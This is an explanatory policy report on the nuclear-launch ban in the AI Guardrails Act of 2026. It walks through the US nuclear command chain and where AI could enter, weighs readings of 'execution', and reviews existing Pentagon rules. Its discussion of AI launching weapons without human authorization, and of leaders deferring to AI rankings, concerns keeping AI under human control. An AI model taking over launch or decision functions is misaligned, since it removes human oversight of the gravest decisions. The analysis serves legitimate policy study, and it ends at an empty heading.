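# The AI Guardrails Act's ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons

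## How is a US nuclear launch ordered, and where could AI enter?

US Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) on 17 March 2026. The bill would limit how the Department of Defense uses artificial intelligence. One of its three prohibitions, the nuclear clause, would bar the department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". What that phrase covers depends on what happens during a launch, which has several steps, each involving different people and machines.

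The steps do four kinds of work:

- *Informing*: detecting a possible attack, judging whether it is real, forecasting what an adversary may do next, and drawing up options for a response.
- *Deciding*: choosing whether to use nuclear weapons, and which option.
- *Transmitting*: confirming that the order comes from the president, encoding it, and getting it to the forces.
- *Executing*: checking the order on arrival, unlocking the weapons and launching them, up to the detonation itself.

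In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) divided the process a little differently, into assessing the situation, developing and weighing courses of action, and directing the force. They were studying the president's decision time, so they had little reason to follow the order down to the crews, but that part of the chain matters a good deal for a ban on "execution".

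### One person's decision

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service says this authority comes from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives more weight to tradition. The National Security Council wrote the rule down in a 1948 paper, NSC-30, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it as recently as 2024.

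The president may consult advisers but can ignore their advice. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

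### The network around the president

The system that supports the decision to launch is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes four parts: the sensors that warn of attack, the command posts on the ground and in aircraft, the links that carry data and orders, and the missiles, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems across the armed services. All of them must meet two competing demands. A presidential order must always get through, even over a damaged network, and no weapon may ever go off without one.

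NC3 grew piece by piece from the 1950s, without an overall design, and had its last big upgrade in the 1980s. The Pentagon is now replacing much of it. As of May 2026, the Space Force planned to launch the first of its new missile-warning satellites that year, the Navy expected new airborne command aircraft in the late 2020s, and the Air Force expected a new flying command center in the mid to late 2030s. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command in charge of nuclear forces, has been responsible for keeping the whole network working since 2018, although the military services still buy most of the parts.

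Replacing the old equipment makes AI a practical question. Much of that equipment was analog, and Knight-Boyle notes that it was largely safe from cyberattack because it wasn't connected to the internet. The new equipment is digital. In *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernization, Hays (2026), a former Pentagon space adviser, points out that the planned satellites for nuclear communications are designed so that AI could be added later.

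### Informing: the first ten minutes

Cold War planners designed the system mainly for a massive missile attack without warning. Missiles from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. The more detailed timings come mostly from outside analysts. Knight-Boyle takes several of hers from a 2019 timeline by Bruce Blair, published by the disarmament group Global Zero.

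Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, STRATCOM's headquarters in Omaha, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Within minutes, warning teams would report how confident they were that the attack was real. Roughly ten minutes after launch, the missiles would come into view of large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland or Britain, depending on where they were launched. The warning system compares satellite and radar data because the satellites detect heat and the radars detect reflected radio waves, so one kind of fault cannot easily cause a false alarm in both. But the president could be on the phone, and could even make a decision, before any radar data arrives.

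During the assessment, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the president on the strike options, which planners prepare long in advance. The planners start from written presidential guidance, select targets, match weapons to them by yield, range and accuracy, and have lawyers review the result. A military aide near the president carries the options in a "black book" inside a satchel called the "football". Jimmy Carter found the original book too dense to use in a hurry, and a later aide compared the simplified version to a Denny's breakfast menu. If none of the options fits, STRATCOM can draft a new one during the crisis, which it calls adaptive planning. This is fairly quick for a handful of weapons but would take too long for a strike with hundreds.

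Most of the uses analysts propose for AI belong in this part of the chain. The simplest is classifying sensor data, which has been partly automated for decades. Computers in the SAGE air-defense network processed radar returns in the 1950s, and the warning satellites of the 1970s automatically separated missile plumes from background heat. Machine learning would extend this automation. Hays describes efforts to tell real missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight, and reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

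Beyond the sensors, software could simulate how an adversary would react to each American move, much like a war game run in near real time. It could also help draft new strike options and propose which weapons should go to which targets. Adaptive planning is an obvious candidate because it is limited by staff time.

Hays sees a real benefit if such tools make warning data clearer, because confirming a warning sooner leaves more time for the conference and lets more people join it. The same tools could also spread a false warning, or one that an adversary planted by corrupting the data. Hays rates predictive maintenance and routine monitoring as the lowest-risk uses, and AI-assisted targeting as medium risk. Hays's highest-risk category includes both launch without human authorization and crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative because they have no time to question it, even though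 a person still makes the choice in the second case.

### Deciding: two minutes or ten

The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, puts the time at two or three minutes at best. The estimates presumably differ because nobody can know in advance how much of the half hour would go into confirming that an attack is under way.

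Both figures assume a plan called "launch under attack", in which the United States fires its missiles before incoming warheads destroy them or cut the lines of command. The president can also choose to wait, because missile submarines might well survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. Chambers and colleagues considered situations in which the president would have hours or even days to decide. They still advised keeping the option of a prompt launch, arguing that it helps deter an attack, and recommended better warning and better-prepared advisers to ease the pressure.

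If there were no attack, a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first would have to contact a command center and would face no deadline. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received such an order unexpectedly would ask what was happening and would likely convene a conference before going further.

An AI system that took over the deciding function would itself choose whether to launch. Hays reports that most analysts reject any such role, and the president's sole authority to order a launch leaves no place for it. A partial role is harder to judge. Suppose a president has three minutes and a screen that ranks one option first. The president formally decides, but the software has already selected the facts and options on the screen, and people under pressure tend to defer to machines. With so little time, informing the president is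 harder to separate from deciding than an organization chart suggests.

### Transmitting: about one minute

To give an order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code proves the caller's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The command center then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted string of reportedly about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, codes that let crews verify the message, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. According to Knight-Boyle, it can be transmitted as little as one minute after the spoken order.

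The message goes out over several routes at once. Satellites and ultra-high-frequency radio carry it to most of the force. Navy aircraft trail long antennas to send it to submerged submarines on very low frequency signals, which penetrate seawater. If an attack has destroyed the fixed command centers, airborne crews can take over their work.

AI could check messages at this stage, flagging any that looked forged or altered. It could also detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute traffic faster than human operators could. Hays rates rerouting a medium risk because a network that reconfigures itself might unintentionally disconnect a key decision-maker, which would in practice shift authority to whoever remained connected.

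### Executing: two to fifteen minutes

Crews would receive the message within seconds. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. The next steps depend on the weapon.

Land-based missiles are the fastest to launch and could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five launch crews of two officers. Every crew enters the number of the strike plan, unlocks the missiles with the codes from the message and, at the set time, turns its keys together. Each crew's turn of the keys counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. On a submarine, a launch reportedly needs the captain and three other officers. It takes about 15 minutes by Knight-Boyle's account, while *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, an older analysis by Lewis, gives 12. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall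 or disarm a missile in flight.

Under the voting rule, a squadron's missiles could still launch even if six of its ten officers refused. Two-person rules and split codes make an accidental or unauthorized launch very unlikely, as Knight-Boyle grants, but they protect much less against a valid order based on a mistake. Any chance of catching such a mistake lies mostly earlier in the chain, in the warning centers and the conference.

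AI could play a small part in execution, by monitoring the status of the weapons or helping crews authenticate an order. It could also replace the crews, with software triggering the launch once certain conditions held. Hays puts launch without human authorization or veto among the gravest risks. He also worries about the permissive action links, the electronic locks on the weapons, which were designed to slow things down. Software tuned for speed would work against that purpose, and an adversary who corrupted it would be tampering with the last technical safeguard.

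### What Strategic Command says it will do

STRATCOM has publicly described using AI in the part of the chain that informs decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the statement, which Hays quotes at length, Cotton said the command needed data scientists and computing platforms at several levels of classification. Cotton also described opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that most of the adoption still lay ahead in early 2025. Cotton promised that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, with a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

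Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has kept to the same course without adding much detail. Salem's *STRATCOM*, a trade-press report from the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, says Correll listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside the modernization of NC3. It is unclear from his list how far the two overlap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* forecasts that AI will first be used in early-warning sensors and in decision-support tools, which sort, predict or recommend but leave the choice to a person.

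Hays wrote that, as of January 2026, the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. But AI can enter NC3 without such a decision. The Pentagon is building AI-enabled networks for conventional war that share data across all the services, and some newer satellite constellations may feed data into nuclear warning although nobody has certified them to the nuclear standard. A warning officer could then be looking at data that an AI system had already filtered for another purpose. No public source lists the AI tools now used in NC3, so the official statements are evidence of intentions more than of present use.

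### How Congress would turn the limit into law

The Slotkin bill could pass on its own, but rules of this kind more usually pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a draft, starting from a base text that committee leaders agree on before other members offer amendments. Slotkin explained in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that inclusion in the base text signals agreement between the parties. The committees amend and approve their drafts, and each chamber debates and votes on its own version. Negotiators from both chambers then settle on a single text, which both chambers must pass before it goes to the president.

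Provisions can change or disappear when the House and Senate negotiate the final text. For fiscal 2019, the House wanted a study of reducing the role of launch under attack in nuclear planning. The compromise with the Senate changed this to a study of how to give the president more time, which led to the report by Chambers and colleagues. The fiscal 2026 act, which the president signed on 18 December 2025, left out a Senate deadline for the new Sentinel land-based missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*.

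A provision's type matters as much as whether it lasts. A statement of policy declares what the United States intends or holds to be right, while a prohibition forbids a specific act. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA is a statement of policy. It declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and leaves the Pentagon to judge what would compromise them. An example of a prohibition is that the Air Force may not deploy fewer than 400 land-based nuclear missiles, and compliance can be checked by counting them. Congress put that minimum in every NDAA from fiscal 2017 until the fiscal 2026 act wrote it into Title 10 of the US Code, the permanent body of military law, where it stays unless Congress votes to change it.

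## What does the nuclear clause of the AI Guardrails Act forbid?

The nuclear clause, in section 2(b) of the U.S. Senate bill, reads in full, "For the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon." The bill doesn't define "execution" or give examples of systems that the clause does or doesn't cover.

The clause covers detonating a nuclear weapon as well as launching one, so it includes gravity bombs, which bomber crews drop and few people would say are launched. It also doesn't distinguish between striking first and striking back, so it would apply to retaliation after an attack on the United States.

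The bill's other two limits have qualifiers. The surveillance limit depends mainly on whether the department has "an individualized, articulable legal basis", and the autonomous-weapons limit applies to lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The nuclear clause has no such qualifier. Taken literally, it forbids using AI in execution even when a person supervises the software and can stop it. Its scope therefore depends mostly on what counts as execution, and a little on what counts as AI and as use.

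### Which software, and whose?

The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law, now section 9401 of Title 15 in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). The law defines AI as "a machine-based system" that works toward objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under this definition, AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to "formulate options for information or action".

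The first sentence alone is broad enough to cover a thermostat, which has a goal set by a person and decides when to heat the room. The second sentence presumably excludes thermostats, because they don't build a model of anything. But the definition still covers much more than chatbots and neural networks. The same section defines machine learning separately, as "an application of artificial intelligence" in which systems improve from data "without being explicitly programmed". If learning is only one application of AI, a program built entirely from hand-written rules can be AI too. The text sets no exact boundary between such a program and ordinary automation, which is awkward for a nuclear force that already relies on automation.

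A smaller uncertainty is how the ban applies to systems that only partly use AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same definition of AI but also defined an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that runs "in whole or in part using AI". The Slotkin bill has no such provision. If one component of a launch console used AI, lawyers would have to determine what that component did and whether that counted as execution.

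The ban applies only to the Department of Defense. This covers nearly all of the launch itself, since the crews, the command centers and Strategic Command all belong to the department. It covers less of the earlier stages: the bill would not apply if White House staff or the CIA used AI to advise a president about a strike, no matter how broadly one read "execution".

The clause also bars only the use of AI and does not mention building it. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, in the press release *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), described safeguards that would apply "across the full AI lifecycle", from development and testing to monitoring after deployment. The bill mentions testing and monitoring only in the paperwork for autonomous-weapons waivers. On the text alone, the Pentagon could develop an AI launch system and test it on unarmed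 missiles.

That gap has practical consequences. In *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, law professors Deeks and Waxman (2023) examined an earlier Senate bill that also restricted use. They pointed out that once an autonomous launch function existed, it might be hard to confine it to the few emergencies in which a president could lawfully override a ban. They suggested that Congress could instead prohibit spending on development, so that the function would never be built.

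### No waiver, and no duty to report

Subsection (c) lets the Secretary of Defense waive only one of the bill's three limits, the one on autonomous weapons in subsection (b)(3). Each waiver lasts up to a year, and the Secretary can renew it. The Secretary must personally certify to the congressional defense committees that extraordinary national security circumstances require the waiver. The Secretary must also certify that the system is no more likely to go against the commander's intent than trained operators are to make errors doing the same work in the same conditions.

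The nuclear ban is in (b)(1), so it cannot be waived through this procedure. A nuclear missile that launched itself would also be an autonomous weapon, so both limits would apply to it. Waiving the limit on autonomous weapons would leave the nuclear ban in force.

The difference in treatment appears deliberate. Slotkin's office argued in its one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, that militaries must settle which decisions stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". That argument is about who should act, so AI can't get an exception for a nuclear launch however well it tests, though an autonomous drone can get one with good test results.

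The nuclear clause has no waiver, and all the bill's reporting duties are attached to waivers, so the Pentagon would not have to notify Congress about the clause. It would not have to explain how it interpreted "execution", or list the AI tools in its nuclear command network that it considered exempt. The bill also sets no penalty, so any sanctions for breaking the nuclear clause would have to come from other law. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the anthropologist Roberto González asked what sanctions military personnel would face for breaking this bill or a similar one from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand.

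### What Slotkin says the clause does

Slotkin argues that Congress has fallen behind in setting limits on AI and should start with the Pentagon. The bill still supports the military's use of AI. Its one-page summary calls for the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale", and section 2(a) declares that the armed forces "must aggressively adopt" it. In an NBC News interview, reprinted in NBC News Clone's *Sen. Elissa Slotkin introduces bill to draw red lines for AI use*, Slotkin called the bill "a neat five pages" and said it was short on purpose, because AI has both very good and very dangerous uses. The bill had no cosponsors. Slotkin wanted it to influence the early work on that year's defense authorization bill.

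The press release quotes Slotkin as saying that the bill ensures "a human is on the switch", which fairly describes a ban on AI in execution. It also states that the legislation ensures the decision to launch "rests solely with the Commander-in-Chief, not machines", which is a stronger claim. The one-page summary says more mildly that the decision "should remain" with the commander in chief.

The bill would leave the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons unchanged, but it doesn't write that authority into statute. The text contains no reference to the president and doesn't specify who decides on a launch or how. Writing the authority into statute would have meant taking a side in a separate argument about whether one person should hold it.

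Other descriptions of the clause also depart from its wording. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the bill would stop the department from using AI to "authorize" nuclear launches. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the fullest legal commentary on that year's military AI bills, refers to a ban on AI in "decisions to launch nuclear weapons". Responsible Statecraft used the verb "deploy", which in military language can mean just stationing a weapon somewhere. Authorizing, deciding and deploying all differ from executing, the word used in the bill, and only the bill's wording would bind the Pentagon.

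### What "execution" could mean

No court has interpreted the clause, and commentators have mostly paraphrased the word "execution" without analyzing it. The readings below are therefore based on comparing the clause's text with how the US government uses the word elsewhere. The Pentagon's lawyers might reach different conclusions.

"Execution" could mean just the final acts of unlocking, firing and detonating a weapon, or it could mean everything from the choice to use a nuclear weapon to the explosion, including the transmission of the order and the weapon's flight. The clause's first word, "for", gives some support to the broader reading, because software can be used for the execution of a launch without firing the missile itself.

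Government usage mostly separates execution from decision. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, places "force execution" after target development, force planning and "decision conferencing". Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, calls for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", where execution plainly comes after the president has decided. The US government's standard formula, which appears in a political declaration it proposed in 2023, is a promise of human involvement in "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Slotkin bill has a counterpart to "executing" but not to "informing".

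The grammar also supports this reading. "For launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" would have been a complete prohibition. Courts generally try to give every word in a statute some effect, and the most likely effect of "the execution of" is to limit the ban to carrying out a launch.

The handbook's execution stage seems to cover the whole operation, including the effort to limit casualties, and not just the turning of keys. So there is a fairly strong case that "execution" excludes the president's decision, but it may include the delivery of the order or the flight of the warhead.

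### Six cases

The two readings give the following results for six possible uses of AI by the Department of Defense.

| Use of AI | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging incoming missiles | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drafting strike options | Allowed | Allowed, if a person really chooses |
| Selecting targets | Allowed | Forbidden once someone has chosen to launch |
| Authenticating or relaying the order | Allowed, unless the software itself unlocks the weapon | Forbidden |
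| Launching automatically if leaders are killed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Guiding or fuzing a warhead after a human order | Guidance allowed, fuzing forbidden | Forbidden |

Missile warning is the clearest example of a use the clause does not forbid. Software that predicts whether a heat signature is a missile counts as AI under the borrowed definition, but it runs before anyone decides whether to launch, and most alarms lead to no launch. The clause would cover this software only if "execution" were stretched to include anything that might influence a president, and that reading would fit poorly with the bill's own call for aggressive adoption of AI.

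Strike options are nearly as clear, because an option on a screen is only a proposal. The narrow reading permits all three functions named in the title of the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), which was written to prepare participants for exercises on AI in nuclear command. Under the broad reading, a critic could say that the software made the choice if a hurried president took the option it ranked first. A Pentagon lawyer would reply that the president approved the option, and would probably win on this text.

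Both readings allow AI to assist with the targeting work that planners do long before a crisis, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's models of how each target would respond to a nuclear blast. They differ if a president orders a strike on a set of targets, such as an enemy's missile forces, and leaves software to pick the aim points. The broad reading forbids this because the software would be filling in part of a launch already under way, while the narrow reading allows it because choosing an aim point is not the same as firing a weapon.

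In other bills, legislators who wanted to restrict targeting named it separately. The earlier bill that Deeks and Waxman studied covered selecting targets as well as launching, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that Gillibrand's bill proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting. This makes it harder to read the word "execution" as including a ban on targeting.

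The choice of reading makes the most practical difference for relaying an order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) of the nuclear command system describes a network that connects the president to "nuclear execution forces". If only those forces execute the order and the network just carries it, AI could route messages around a jammed satellite without breaking the ban. Crews of the Navy's E-6B aircraft relay launch orders, but they can also launch Minuteman missiles themselves if the ground centers fail. On the narrow reading, AI could help them relay orders but not launch missiles.

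Authentication is closer to the launch itself. Section 1638 lists the "validation of communications from command authorities" separately from human action in execution, which suggests that Congress considered them different safeguards. Software that warns a crew about a suspicious message would therefore pass the narrow test. It would fail if its approval unlocked a weapon with no further act by a person, because unlocking is one of the final acts.

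The clause is strongest against a system that launches by itself after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Such a system fires the weapons, so both readings forbid it. The word "execution" may even cover this case better than "decision" would. If a president ordered in advance that the missiles should fly under certain conditions, defenders of the system could argue that a human had made the decision and the machine was only carrying it out. That argument might work against a ban on AI decisions, such as the one Liang found in the Senate committee's draft of June 2026, which covers any AI "decision to initiate the launch or detonation". It fails against a ban on AI execution because it admits that the AI carries out the launch.

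The clause still has two weak points. First, a crude trigger that fires when it loses contact with headquarters and seismometers register explosions might contain no model of the world, and so might not be AI under the borrowed definition. The bill could therefore allow the simplest doomsday device while forbidding a more discriminating one. Second, the verb "using" is ambiguous. If the department uses such a system only when it fires, the violation comes too late for anyone to stop the launch. The more sensible reading is that putting the system on alert already counts as use.

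The clause forbids AI in a warhead's fuze on any reading, because the fuze sets off the warhead and "detonating" is one of the two acts the clause names. This holds even when the president gave the order and human crews turned the keys. An ordinary fuze that fires at a preset height probably isn't AI, but one that used sensor data on the way down to model the terrain and pick the best height would be. According to the handbook, a burst high enough in the air can prevent significant fallout. The oddest result is that the narrow reading could permit AI to choose which city district to aim at but forbid it to choose a height that spares the survivors from fallout.

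Guidance happens between launch and detonation, so on a narrow reading it counts as neither. But a missile's flight is arguably most of what executing a strike involves, and the handbook's use of the word "execute" gives some support to this broader reading.

### Is the clause too narrow?

The first objection is that the clause restricts the wrong stage of the process. Two-person crews already handle the launch itself, and the more likely danger is that a person gives a mistaken order because software supplied a false warning or a bad recommendation. Just Security criticizes all of that year's bills on similar grounds, arguing that most AI that affects civilians, including the decision-support tools used to develop targets, falls outside the prohibitions and depends on other safeguards. The Slotkin bill has few such safeguards, and Just Security found that it was the only proposal that did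 nothing to ensure that the people operating AI systems understand them.

The narrow reading also leaves a gap that Slotkin surely didn't intend. If execution begins only after the decision, the text does not forbid an AI system from making the decision, as long as human crews carry it out. An officer could receive a machine's order, check the codes and turn the key, and a human would still be on the switch. The president's sole authority and existing Pentagon policy are both obstacles to such an arrangement, but the nuclear clause would forbid it only if a court adopted the broad reading.

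The best defense of a narrow ban is that its narrowness lets Congress make it absolute. Almost nobody needs AI to launch a nuclear weapon, so Congress can forbid it without a waiver and without first deciding how much software a warning center should use. Just Security calls Slotkin's approach "narrower but potentially less disputed", and Slotkin told NOTUS that the country needed limits that were "reasonable and not overly dictatorial". A flat ban may also be a poor fit for decision support, since the same tool can clear up a false alarm or cause one. Gillibrand's bill would require senior officials to approve such uses and notify Congress.

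This is a good answer to the complaint about warnings and strike options, but not to the one about the decision itself. A ban on letting AI decide to launch would be just as narrow and easy to defend, and inserting the words "the decision to launch or" in the clause would have added one.

### Is the clause too broad?

The opposite objection is that the clause, which makes no exception for systems under human control, could stop the Pentagon from using software that makes the system safer and leaves people fully in charge. Examples might include a program that helps a launch crew spot a forged order and a network that gets a genuine order through after an attack. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop section 1638, interprets that policy as allowing AI in both early warning and strategic communications. A broad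 reading of the Slotkin clause would remove much of the permission for communications. Cautious officials might also avoid borderline tools because the bill offers no waiver.

But the worst of these results depend on the broad reading, which has less support in the text. Under the narrow reading, relay networks and advisory checks remain legal, and the definition of AI probably exempts the simple automation in older equipment. The Pentagon would clearly lose the option of using AI to unlock, fire or detonate a nuclear weapon. It has managed without that so far, and missile crews can already launch so quickly that software would save little time.

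The AI fuze is the exception, because the clause forbids it under any reading of "execution". Congress could exempt it by name. A general exception for AI under human supervision, though a more obvious fix, would do much more harm than the problem it solved. It would add wording like the autonomous-weapons limit's "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" to the nuclear clause. González called that wording a loophole because the bill never defines "appropriate". With such an exception, the Pentagon could argue that software may fire a nuclear missile as long as an officer is watching.

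## Which Pentagon rules already applied when the bill was introduced?

In late February 2026, less than three weeks before Slotkin introduced the bill, a senior defense official told the Washington Post that Pentagon policy was still to keep "a human in the loop" for every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. The official said the department was not considering any policy that would give AI that decision. The story also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). If the official was right, the bill's nuclear clause might only repeat a rule the Pentagon already follows.

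Three executive-branch documents bore on the question when Slotkin introduced the bill. None had the force of a statute.

| Document | Rule on nuclear use | Who can change it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | A human "in the loop" for critical steps in informing and executing the president's decision | The president or the Defense Department | The administration restated the pledge in May 2026 |
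| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | None by name, only general rules on autonomous weapons | The Defense Department, which must then notify Congress | The president has ordered a rewrite, but no new version is public |
| National security AI framework (October 2024) | Agencies may not remove the human "in the loop" | The president | The president rescinded it in June 2026 |

### The pledge in the Nuclear Posture Review

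The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), which set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy and the forces it wanted, contains a pledge to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to" informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The pledge ends a paragraph about accidental and unauthorized launches and how much time a president would have to think. That paragraph doesn't mention AI, so the pledge would also apply to a crude automatic trigger that falls outside the Slotkin bill's definition of AI.

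The pledge covers more of the launch process than the nuclear clause does, but it restricts AI less at each step. If software reported an attack directly to the president without an officer checking the alarm, that would violate the pledge, because warning is part of informing the president, but not the nuclear clause. If a launch crew confirmed an order on a screen and AI software then unlocked and fired the missile, the clause would forbid it, but the pledge would probably permit it because the crew was in the loop.

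A statute required the Pentagon to write the review, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023). But the review's contents were not law. The 2022 review superseded the guidance in the 2018 one and announced the cancellation of a Navy weapons program. A later administration could drop the human-in-the-loop pledge just as easily.

The Trump administration has not dropped the commitment to keep a human in the loop. General Cotton repeated it almost word for word to the Senate in March 2025. The administration restated it in a May 2026 report for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. In the new version, the administration promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions but omits the reference to "all actions critical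 to" them. The omission may just be for brevity, but a single person somewhere in the warning process would satisfy the new wording if it is read literally. The defense official's version in February was narrower still, covering only the decision whether to use nuclear weapons.

Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, told senators on 3 March 2026 that the administration would not conduct a formal posture review. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* quotes him praising the "declaratory policy and so forth" of Trump's first term. Declaratory policy is what a government announces about when it might use nuclear weapons. The 2022 review covers declaratory policy and the human-in-the-loop pledge in separate sections, so Colby's remark gives little indication of whether the pledge survives.

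Colby has since been leading a less formal "nuclear strategy review". The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that he wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", a long-standing requirement that calls for a massive nuclear attack on an adversary. The Pentagon is also reviewing its guidance on using nuclear weapons, which Colby described in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) as being more about the responsibilities of the Strategic Command commander and the authorities of the defense secretary. Neither aim concerns AI directly, but the Pentagon could keep, reword or omit the pledge when it finishes this work, without a vote in Congress.

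### Does Directive 3000.09 reach nuclear weapons?

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is its general policy on weapons that can act on their own, and replaced a 2012 version. Neither its rules nor its list of exemptions contains the word "nuclear", so the directive applies to nuclear weapons only where its general terms cover them.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A missile force that chose its own targets and fired at them would qualify. Two undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve such a system before the Pentagon could begin formal development, and senior officials would have to approve it again before the Pentagon could field it.

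The directive is less clear about a system that automatically launched a prepared strike plan. It has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Software in these weapons may control other functions, including the "timing of when to fire". US planners choose nuclear targets long before a crisis, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a machine that decided only when to launch was semi-autonomous and didn't need the senior review. But the directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and a planner who picked the targets years earlier may not count as one.

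Whichever category applied, the weapon would have to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary from weapon to weapon. The service also notes that human judgment doesn't require a person to control the weapon manually. A commander's decision about when and why to use it can be enough. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

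The directive does not apply to systems that aren't weapons, which presumably excludes most of the warning and communications network around the president. It also exempts unguided munitions, so it would not cover a simple gravity bomb of any yield. But the directive covers design, development and testing, while the Slotkin bill's nuclear clause covers only use, so the directive would do more to restrict building an autonomous launch system that was left switched off.

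Pentagon officials have described Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive doesn't require this, though it may be true in practice. The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets with no further human action.

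The directive binds everyone in the Defense Department, including the combatant commands. The deputy secretary approved the 2023 version, and the department can replace it without legislation. Congress has required only that the department keep it informed. The secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The fiscal 2026 NDAA also requires notice of waivers, and the department must send Congress a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The committees would therefore learn if the department weakened the directive, but Congress would have to pass new legislation to reverse the change.

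### The 2024 list of forbidden uses

The third document resembled the nuclear clause most closely. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security. An accompanying framework barred agencies from pursuing certain uses of AI, including removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

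The framework turned the posture review's pledge into a prohibition. Unlike the Slotkin bill, it applied to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. But like the pledge, it allowed AI to help carry out a launch as long as people still performed the critical steps.

A presidential memorandum directs the executive branch, and the next president can cancel it. Trump left this one in place for more than 16 months, so the prohibition still applied when Slotkin introduced the bill, but it ended less than three months later.

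### "Any lawful use"

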